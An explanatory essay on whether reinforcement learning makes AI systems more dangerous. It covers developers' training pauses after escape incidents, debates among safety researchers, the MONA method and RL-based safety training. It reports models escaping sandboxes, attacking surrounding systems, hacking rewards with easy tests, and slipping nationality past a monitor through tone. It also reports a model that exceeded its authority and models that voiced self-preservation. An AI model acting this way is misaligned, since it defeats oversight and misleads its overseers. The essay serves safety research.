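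OpenAI has also published guidelines that apply only to the RL stage. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of them: developers should avoid rewarding cheating, keep records that agents can't alter, and stop a run automatically if a serious alert goes unanswered. Automated graders also shouldn't see a model's reasoning, because training could then reward reasoning that looks innocent, which would make a plan to cheat harder to detect through monitoring.

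By November, OpenAI was describing different protections for different stages. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that alignment is less certain during training, so the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring then. Once a model is in use and has wider access, more depends on its own behaviour. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This would limit the damage from an escape if a person or program noticed it.

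### Training or tools

One could accept all of this and still argue that the danger comes from the tools, and that a capable model trained only by imitation would also be dangerous if it had a command line and a route to the internet. The evaluation incidents support this argument, because no training was going on when they happened. OpenAI's explanation of its earlier monitoring supports it too. That monitoring had concentrated on large RL runs and internal deployments, which OpenAI considered its riskiest work because they could combine advanced capabilities with tools, sensitive systems and networks. Once OpenAI thought Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, inside or outside RL.

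Developers can pretrain and fine-tune a model without connecting it to anything, whereas RL on tasks with tools requires connecting the model to those tools while its behaviour is still changing. RL can also make escapes more likely each time one succeeds. Suppose an agent escapes in one out of every million attempts at its tasks. If the rate stays the same, a million attempts produce one escape on average. If escaping helps with the tasks, and training doubles the rate after every 100,000 attempts, they produce about 102 on average. An imitation-trained agent with the same tools and the same initial tendency would not get worse in this way unless developers trained it on its own successes.

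Reinforcement can also make escapes less frequent, if graders reliably penalise them. OpenAI built a simulated test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several changes, from pretraining to more careful grading during RL. Astra may have recognised the tests, so its perfect score doesn't prove that it would behave well elsewhere.

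The improvement also did not fully carry over to the next model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its authority. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hoped to do further RL on the same base model. The company evidently thought different RL could produce a better result.

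The pauses are good evidence that developers doubted their own safeguards, since two close competitors decided that some RL on their most capable models was too risky to continue without better containment. OpenAI later argued for common standards, citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause. Both companies resumed RL after making changes, so they seem to regard the risk as manageable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits on its pace.

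The pauses are weak evidence that RL is more dangerous than other training. These companies gave unfinished models tools during the RL stage, so escapes during training were most likely to happen then, regardless of how reward affects a model's aims. The companies have since become more cautious about pretraining too. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. No particular incident led to the decision. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects stopping AI development, but argues that companies need to slow down enough to make it safe.

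OpenAI has proposed industry-wide limits that depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that one suggested measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss in next-token prediction. Pretraining directly lowers perplexity, so a model could reach a limit based on it before any RL began.

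## Whether avoiding reinforcement learning would be safer at equal capability

A developer who does less RL may need a more heavily pretrained model to do the same work, so limiting RL can conflict with limiting pretraining. Chris Leong raised this trade-off in 2024, in the LessWrong question that porby answered. He asked whether, for a given level of capability, a model would be safer if developers trained it with as little RL as possible.

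### Same model, same capability or same usefulness

The answer depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold the base model fixed, we are comparing a model before and after RL. Most people in this debate think RL adds risk in that case, if only because it makes the model more capable. If we hold capability fixed, we are comparing a smaller model that has had a lot of RL with a larger one that has had none.

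We could also hold usefulness fixed. Usefulness differs from capability because a model may be able to do something and still not do it when asked. For example, a base model that could repair a program might respond to a bug report by continuing it as a forum thread in which nobody finds the bug.

One commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* considered Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model that reasons at length, riskier than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. But if two models performed equally well on tests, the commenter would worry more about one that did all its reasoning internally than about one that used RL and a written chain of thought.

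The essay's author objected to holding capability fixed, arguing that developers should first stay below a dangerous level of capability and only then ask which method reaches the permitted level most safely. The commenter replied that a dangerous capability can be acceptable if safeguards are strong enough to prevent its use. For example, GPT-4 had information that would help someone build weapons but usually refused to share it. However, people had already found prompts that got around such refusals, so refusals protect less well than the absence of the information would.

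### Greenblatt's case for some reinforcement learning

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Leong mainly by arguing that without RL, developers might need a much smarter model to get the same work done, and that much of the danger from AI depends on how smart the model is. For example, he thought that getting research from a pure predictor by choosing what it predicts, as Hubinger and colleagues proposed, would require a dramatically smarter model than getting it with RL.

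In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with SFT and RLHF to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was trained with neither. SFT accounted for part of the improvement, so a developer who avoided only RL would lose less than this comparison suggests.

A larger base model also leaves more capability for someone else to bring out with RL. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs a model that completes 80 per cent of certain tasks. With RL, it can start from a small base model that completes 40 per cent and raise that to 80. Without RL, it has to train a much larger base model to reach 80 per cent, and RL would raise that model to 98. Anyone who stole the larger model could do the extra training. Leong had a similar worry about research, that a method that reached high capability without RL would probably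 reach even higher capability once somebody added RL, and that somebody would want to.

Greenblatt's argument is less persuasive if very smart predictors aren't dangerous. Cohen and Hutter, who expect advanced RL agents to be catastrophic, have argued that imitation learners don't threaten humanity's existence. They consider it implausible that part of such a network would take over the network's behaviour to pursue goals of its own. Someone who agrees with them can accept a much larger predictor in exchange for less RL, although people could still misuse the predictor.

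Greenblatt doesn't defend all RL. Some risky properties, such as being a competent agent that knows something about its own abilities, are probably necessary for very useful work, so any training method would have to produce them. He would cut the RL that teaches dangerous things without adding much usefulness, and he names two kinds:

- RL that teaches clever strategies people wouldn't think of and don't understand
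- RL on outcomes, with a check that the model can exploit and does exploit a significant part of the time

He worries less about RL in which a person reads a whole attempt and rates how good it seems. This can teach a model to flatter, or to lie when a lie would raise its rating, but the rating doesn't depend on what the attempt achieves in the world. He thinks building AI that vastly exceeds people at everything would eventually require the first kind of RL, but that we could get almost everything we want from AI without it. Cutting these kinds of RL would still make a model less useful, and making up the loss would take a smarter base model. He didn't estimate how much smarter.

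### Other sources of goals

Seth Herd, who also answered Leong, began by asking "Compared to what?" People want agents because agents get things done, and an agent has to get its goals from somewhere, so Herd thinks we can judge the safety of RL only against another way of supplying goals. He would state the goals in ordinary language to a system that does most of its thinking in language. Training by prediction can use far more data than people could label, so he expects it to produce better representations of the world, including of things we might want an agent to pursue.

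Well before ChatGPT, many AI researchers expected future systems to learn human concepts from unlabelled data, so that people could use those concepts to give instructions. In an essay from that time, *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, advised safety researchers not to rely on this, and to assume only that they could train systems on tasks where they could give feedback. He used "reinforcement learning" broadly enough to include supervised learning, so he was not arguing for rewards over labels.

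He gives the example of a system that learns to recognise which scenes contain people. If it trains on human labels, we can predict that a more sophisticated version will match the labels more closely, including their mistakes. We have less reason to expect that a system without labels would learn which scenes really contain people, though we might hope so. Relying on that hope is even riskier when the system is learning the concept "good".

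Christiano's other reasons were practical. Researchers could experiment on existing methods, those methods would matter most if powerful AI arrived soon, and future systems would probably still use some training on feedback. The last expectation has held up well. Language models learn most of their concepts through prediction, as the other researchers hoped, but developers still use SFT and RL to make them follow instructions. Herd's alternative therefore involves some RL in practice, though this RL at least leaves the choice of goal to whoever gives the instructions.

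### Whether strong capabilities require reinforcement learning

Byrnes thinks that avoiding RL will stop being an option as AI becomes more capable. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts a shift to AI that shares the brain's main algorithmic tricks, which let people invent science and technology from scratch and carry out big projects. If he is also right that competent behaviour in brains comes entirely from RL, a plan to avoid RL is a plan never to build AGI. Byrnes accepts that someone could defend such a plan, but thinks it would be misleading to call it a solution to AGI safety.

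Byrnes's main example is an AI that comes up with an innovative business, founds the company and grows it to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human help. The AI can't simply imitate examples, because nobody has tried the plan before. Jeff Bezos didn't learn to build Amazon from detailed records of other founders' thoughts either. Byrnes believes that brains learn to do this by constantly marking their own ideas as good or bad, and a person couldn't label an AI's billion or so thoughts by hand.

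Another participant in the same online discussion proposed a substitute for RL. Developers would reduce the scores from whatever rating system they would have used for RL to two labels, good enough and not good enough. They would label a huge collection of attempts, pretrain a model on the labelled collection, and then ask the model for an attempt that is good enough. The model's behaviour should be easier to predict because this method doesn't push it towards the highest scores, where a flawed rating is most likely to go wrong.

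This resembles a Decision Transformer with a modest target, but the collection of attempts is hard to obtain. If people made the attempts, the model may not get far beyond what people can do. If earlier versions of the model made them, the developers are again filtering a model's own attempts, which Qin and Springenberg showed to be a form of RL.

Byrnes also invented a version of chess in which rooks and bishops can move at most four squares, and asked how anyone could quickly build a superhuman player for it without RL. A reader replied that it would be easy to take a chess program from before 2017, edit the rules and perhaps lower the values of those two pieces. Byrnes conceded that it was a bad example. The old program would win by searching through possible moves, so superhuman performance doesn't always require learning from reward. But Byrnes considers search dangerous too, as the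 title of *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* shows.

The history of language models gives Byrnes some support. He says he has expected since about 2020 that powerful AI would need RL, and companies have since relied on RLVR for much of their progress. But letting a model think for longer can replace some RL. In OpenAI's graphs for o1, a tenfold increase in computing power at the time of use raised the score on a mathematics competition about twice as much as a tenfold increase in computing power for RL. Raising the score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent took about 100 times more computing power at the time of use, so the same gain from RL, at half the slope, would take about 10,000 times more. However, o1 had already learned through RL to make good use of long reasoning, so although the graphs show that further RL took a lot of computing power, they don't show whether a developer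 could do without RL.

### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

Developers who use RL can still choose safer forms of it. One is process-based feedback, which scores each step of the work by how good it looks, whereas outcome-based feedback scores the result. Greenblatt thinks large amounts of high-quality process feedback might make AI more useful before models become much smarter. But it might require a huge amount of skilled human labour, so he suspects companies will use less of it than would be best for safety.

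Scoring the steps doesn't solve the problem by itself, because ordinary RL also gives an early step credit for the rewards that later steps receive. A model can still learn to take a step that looks fine and prepares a cheat. *MONA*, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, breaks this connection:

1. The developer divides the task into steps that are small enough to evaluate.
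2. The model takes one step.
3. An overseer, which can be a person or another model, scores the step for its immediate merits and for how useful it seems likely to be later. The score must not depend on what the step actually leads to.
4. Training makes the step more or less likely on the basis of that score alone.

Ordinary RL trains the model to maximise the expected return, which includes all later rewards. With MONA, the model learns to choose the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximises only

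$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. RL no longer gives the model any incentive to follow a long plan unless the overseer can see why each step is worth taking. The overseer doesn't have to notice that a plan is bad, because a plan with no visible merit earns nothing.

The Google DeepMind researchers tried this on a two-step programming task with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first turned a problem description into tests, and received a reward if the tests were valid and correct, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. It then wrote a program and received a reward if the program passed those tests.

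Suppose that easy tests and thorough tests both earn a reward of 1 in the first step, and that the program then passes all the easy tests but only 60 per cent of the thorough ones. Ordinary RL credits the easy tests with a total of 2 and the thorough ones with 1.6, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits both with 1, so training doesn't push the model towards either. In the experiment, the model trained with ordinary RL did learn to write easy tests. It received a high reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. Models trained with MONA received less reward but wrote better programs, even though they had also tried writing easy tests during training.

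The second task was to review loan applications without considering nationality. The model rewrote each application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided using only the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary RL, the model's decisions were nearly perfect and it rarely received a penalty, because it had learned to convey nationality through its tone. In one case, it summarised the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 70 per cent, and changing the nationality made little difference.

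Ordinary RL taught the model to get past the monitor, which is a serious warning about using a monitor as part of the reward. The scores were identical for the two methods in both tasks, so the difference came only from whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

### What the safer forms cost

The third test was the grid world in which an agent can block a camera so that it can push a second box into a hole. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the original researchers' released data for a neural-network agent. The agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases after ordinary RL and never after MONA. That version of MONA used perfect approval, which real tasks don't offer, so Heath trained another model to supply the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with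 perfect approval.

Heath attributes the low figure to too little optimisation. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original experiment used about a million. The absence of cheating is therefore also weak evidence, because an agent that has barely learned to push one box is unlikely to discover how to block the camera and push two.

MONA also depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. If the overseer based approval on the real outcome, MONA would be the same as ordinary RL. In another version of the loan experiment, approval was based on the result when a frozen model completed the task. The model in training learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen model through its tone, and the cheating returned. A prediction market might judge complicated plans better than one overseer, but the traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward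 without telling anyone why.

MONA doesn't prevent cheats that fit in a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to every test. The researchers argue that such cheats are usually easier to detect and less harmful, as long as designers keep the steps small. MONA also wouldn't remove a long-term goal that a model might have acquired outside RL.

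MONA's main drawback is weaker performance. In a game against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that leading players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it in advance. MONA therefore loses much of what Greenblatt's first kind of RL can teach. It can still outperform imitation, because people can often recognise a good step that they wouldn't have thought of.

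In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. When a reader asked in the online discussion of *MONA* why companies weren't already using it if it worked, Rohin Shah, who worked on the method, replied that there wasn't yet much serious reward hacking and that MONA would often reduce the measured reward. The first reason looks much weaker after the incidents during OpenAI's RL runs in 2026. An overseer would presumably not have approved of agents searching for hidden evaluation code. But the published tests of MONA on language models had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about how well it would work on tasks with hundreds of steps.

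### Reinforcement learning as a safety method

Developers also use RL to make models safer. In an early study of this, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to correct a side effect of RLHF. A model whose RLHF training used only ratings of helpfulness sometimes talked as if it wanted power or feared being shut down. When someone asked how it would protect something essential for its survival, it suggested secrecy, force and deception.

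Constitutional AI replaces many of the human ratings with ratings from a model that follows written principles. One model writes two answers to a question, and a second model picks the answer that better fits a principle. A preference model learns to predict these choices, and RL trains the final model to write answers that the preference model scores highly. Kundu and colleagues wrote principles against five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, and the resulting preference model was much better at favouring answers without those traits. A single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity, worked almost as well. After RL on that principle, a model expressed such desires much less often than one trained on the usual list of principles.

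The study is now mostly of historical interest because it measured what models said. Its tests included yes-or-no questions about whether a model would endorse a statement, such as one about shaping politics to suit its goals. The researchers did not claim that the models had desires. Good answers to such questions don't guarantee good conduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that RLHF improved their model's behavior in conversation but not when it worked with tools.

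Later work measures actions. In deliberative alignment, a model first learns from examples of reasoning about written safety rules, and RL then rewards it for following the rules. This training almost eliminated o3's covert actions in tests. OpenAI also credited more careful grading during RL, among other changes, for Astra's good behaviour in the simulated Hugging Face evaluation. The models may have recognised that they were being tested, and neither result isolates the effect of RL. But a developer who gave up RL completely would need another way to achieve such improvements.

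The participant who proposed the two labels doubts that RL is the right tool for teaching good behaviour. A program that checks formal proofs may produce ratings with no flaws for a model to exploit, but nobody knows how to rate good behaviour so reliably, and a model smarter than its makers would probably find the flaws. On this view, RL is safer for teaching mathematics than for teaching ethics. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* takes the opposite position, accepting RLHF but objecting to RL on hard problems. The disagreement is about whether flawed ratings or increased capability is the greater danger. The KL penalty that usually accompanies RLHF makes flawed ratings less dangerous for now.

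### What a developer could do

A developer whose first priority is to stay below a dangerous level of capability would limit both pretraining and RL. As the 2024 essay suggests, it could still build fairly complex products by having a simple language model work in many small stages and use tools. Its products would probably be worse than those of competitors who used more RL, and it would have to accept that or persuade governments to limit all developers.

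A developer who agrees with Greenblatt would decide what work the model needs to do, then look for the safest mix of base model and RL that can do it. They would use more process feedback and drop tasks whose checks the model keeps exploiting. They might keep outcome rewards for formal proofs and use MONA where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

Herd's approach would use RL mainly to teach a model to follow instructions, and would put the model's goals in those instructions. Keeping the model's reasoning readable would also be important. One proposal is to have another model periodically rephrase the reasoning during training, which makes it harder to hide information in the choice of words.

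If Byrnes is right, these measures may keep today's language models fairly safe, but they don't provide a way to build the more powerful systems he expects. A developer who accepts his argument would have to find a reward function that makes an agent care about people, or not build one. Scientist AI is an attempt to provide some of the benefits without such an agent. Anyone who found a way to reach high capability without RL would also have to decide whether to publish it, because other developers could then add RL.
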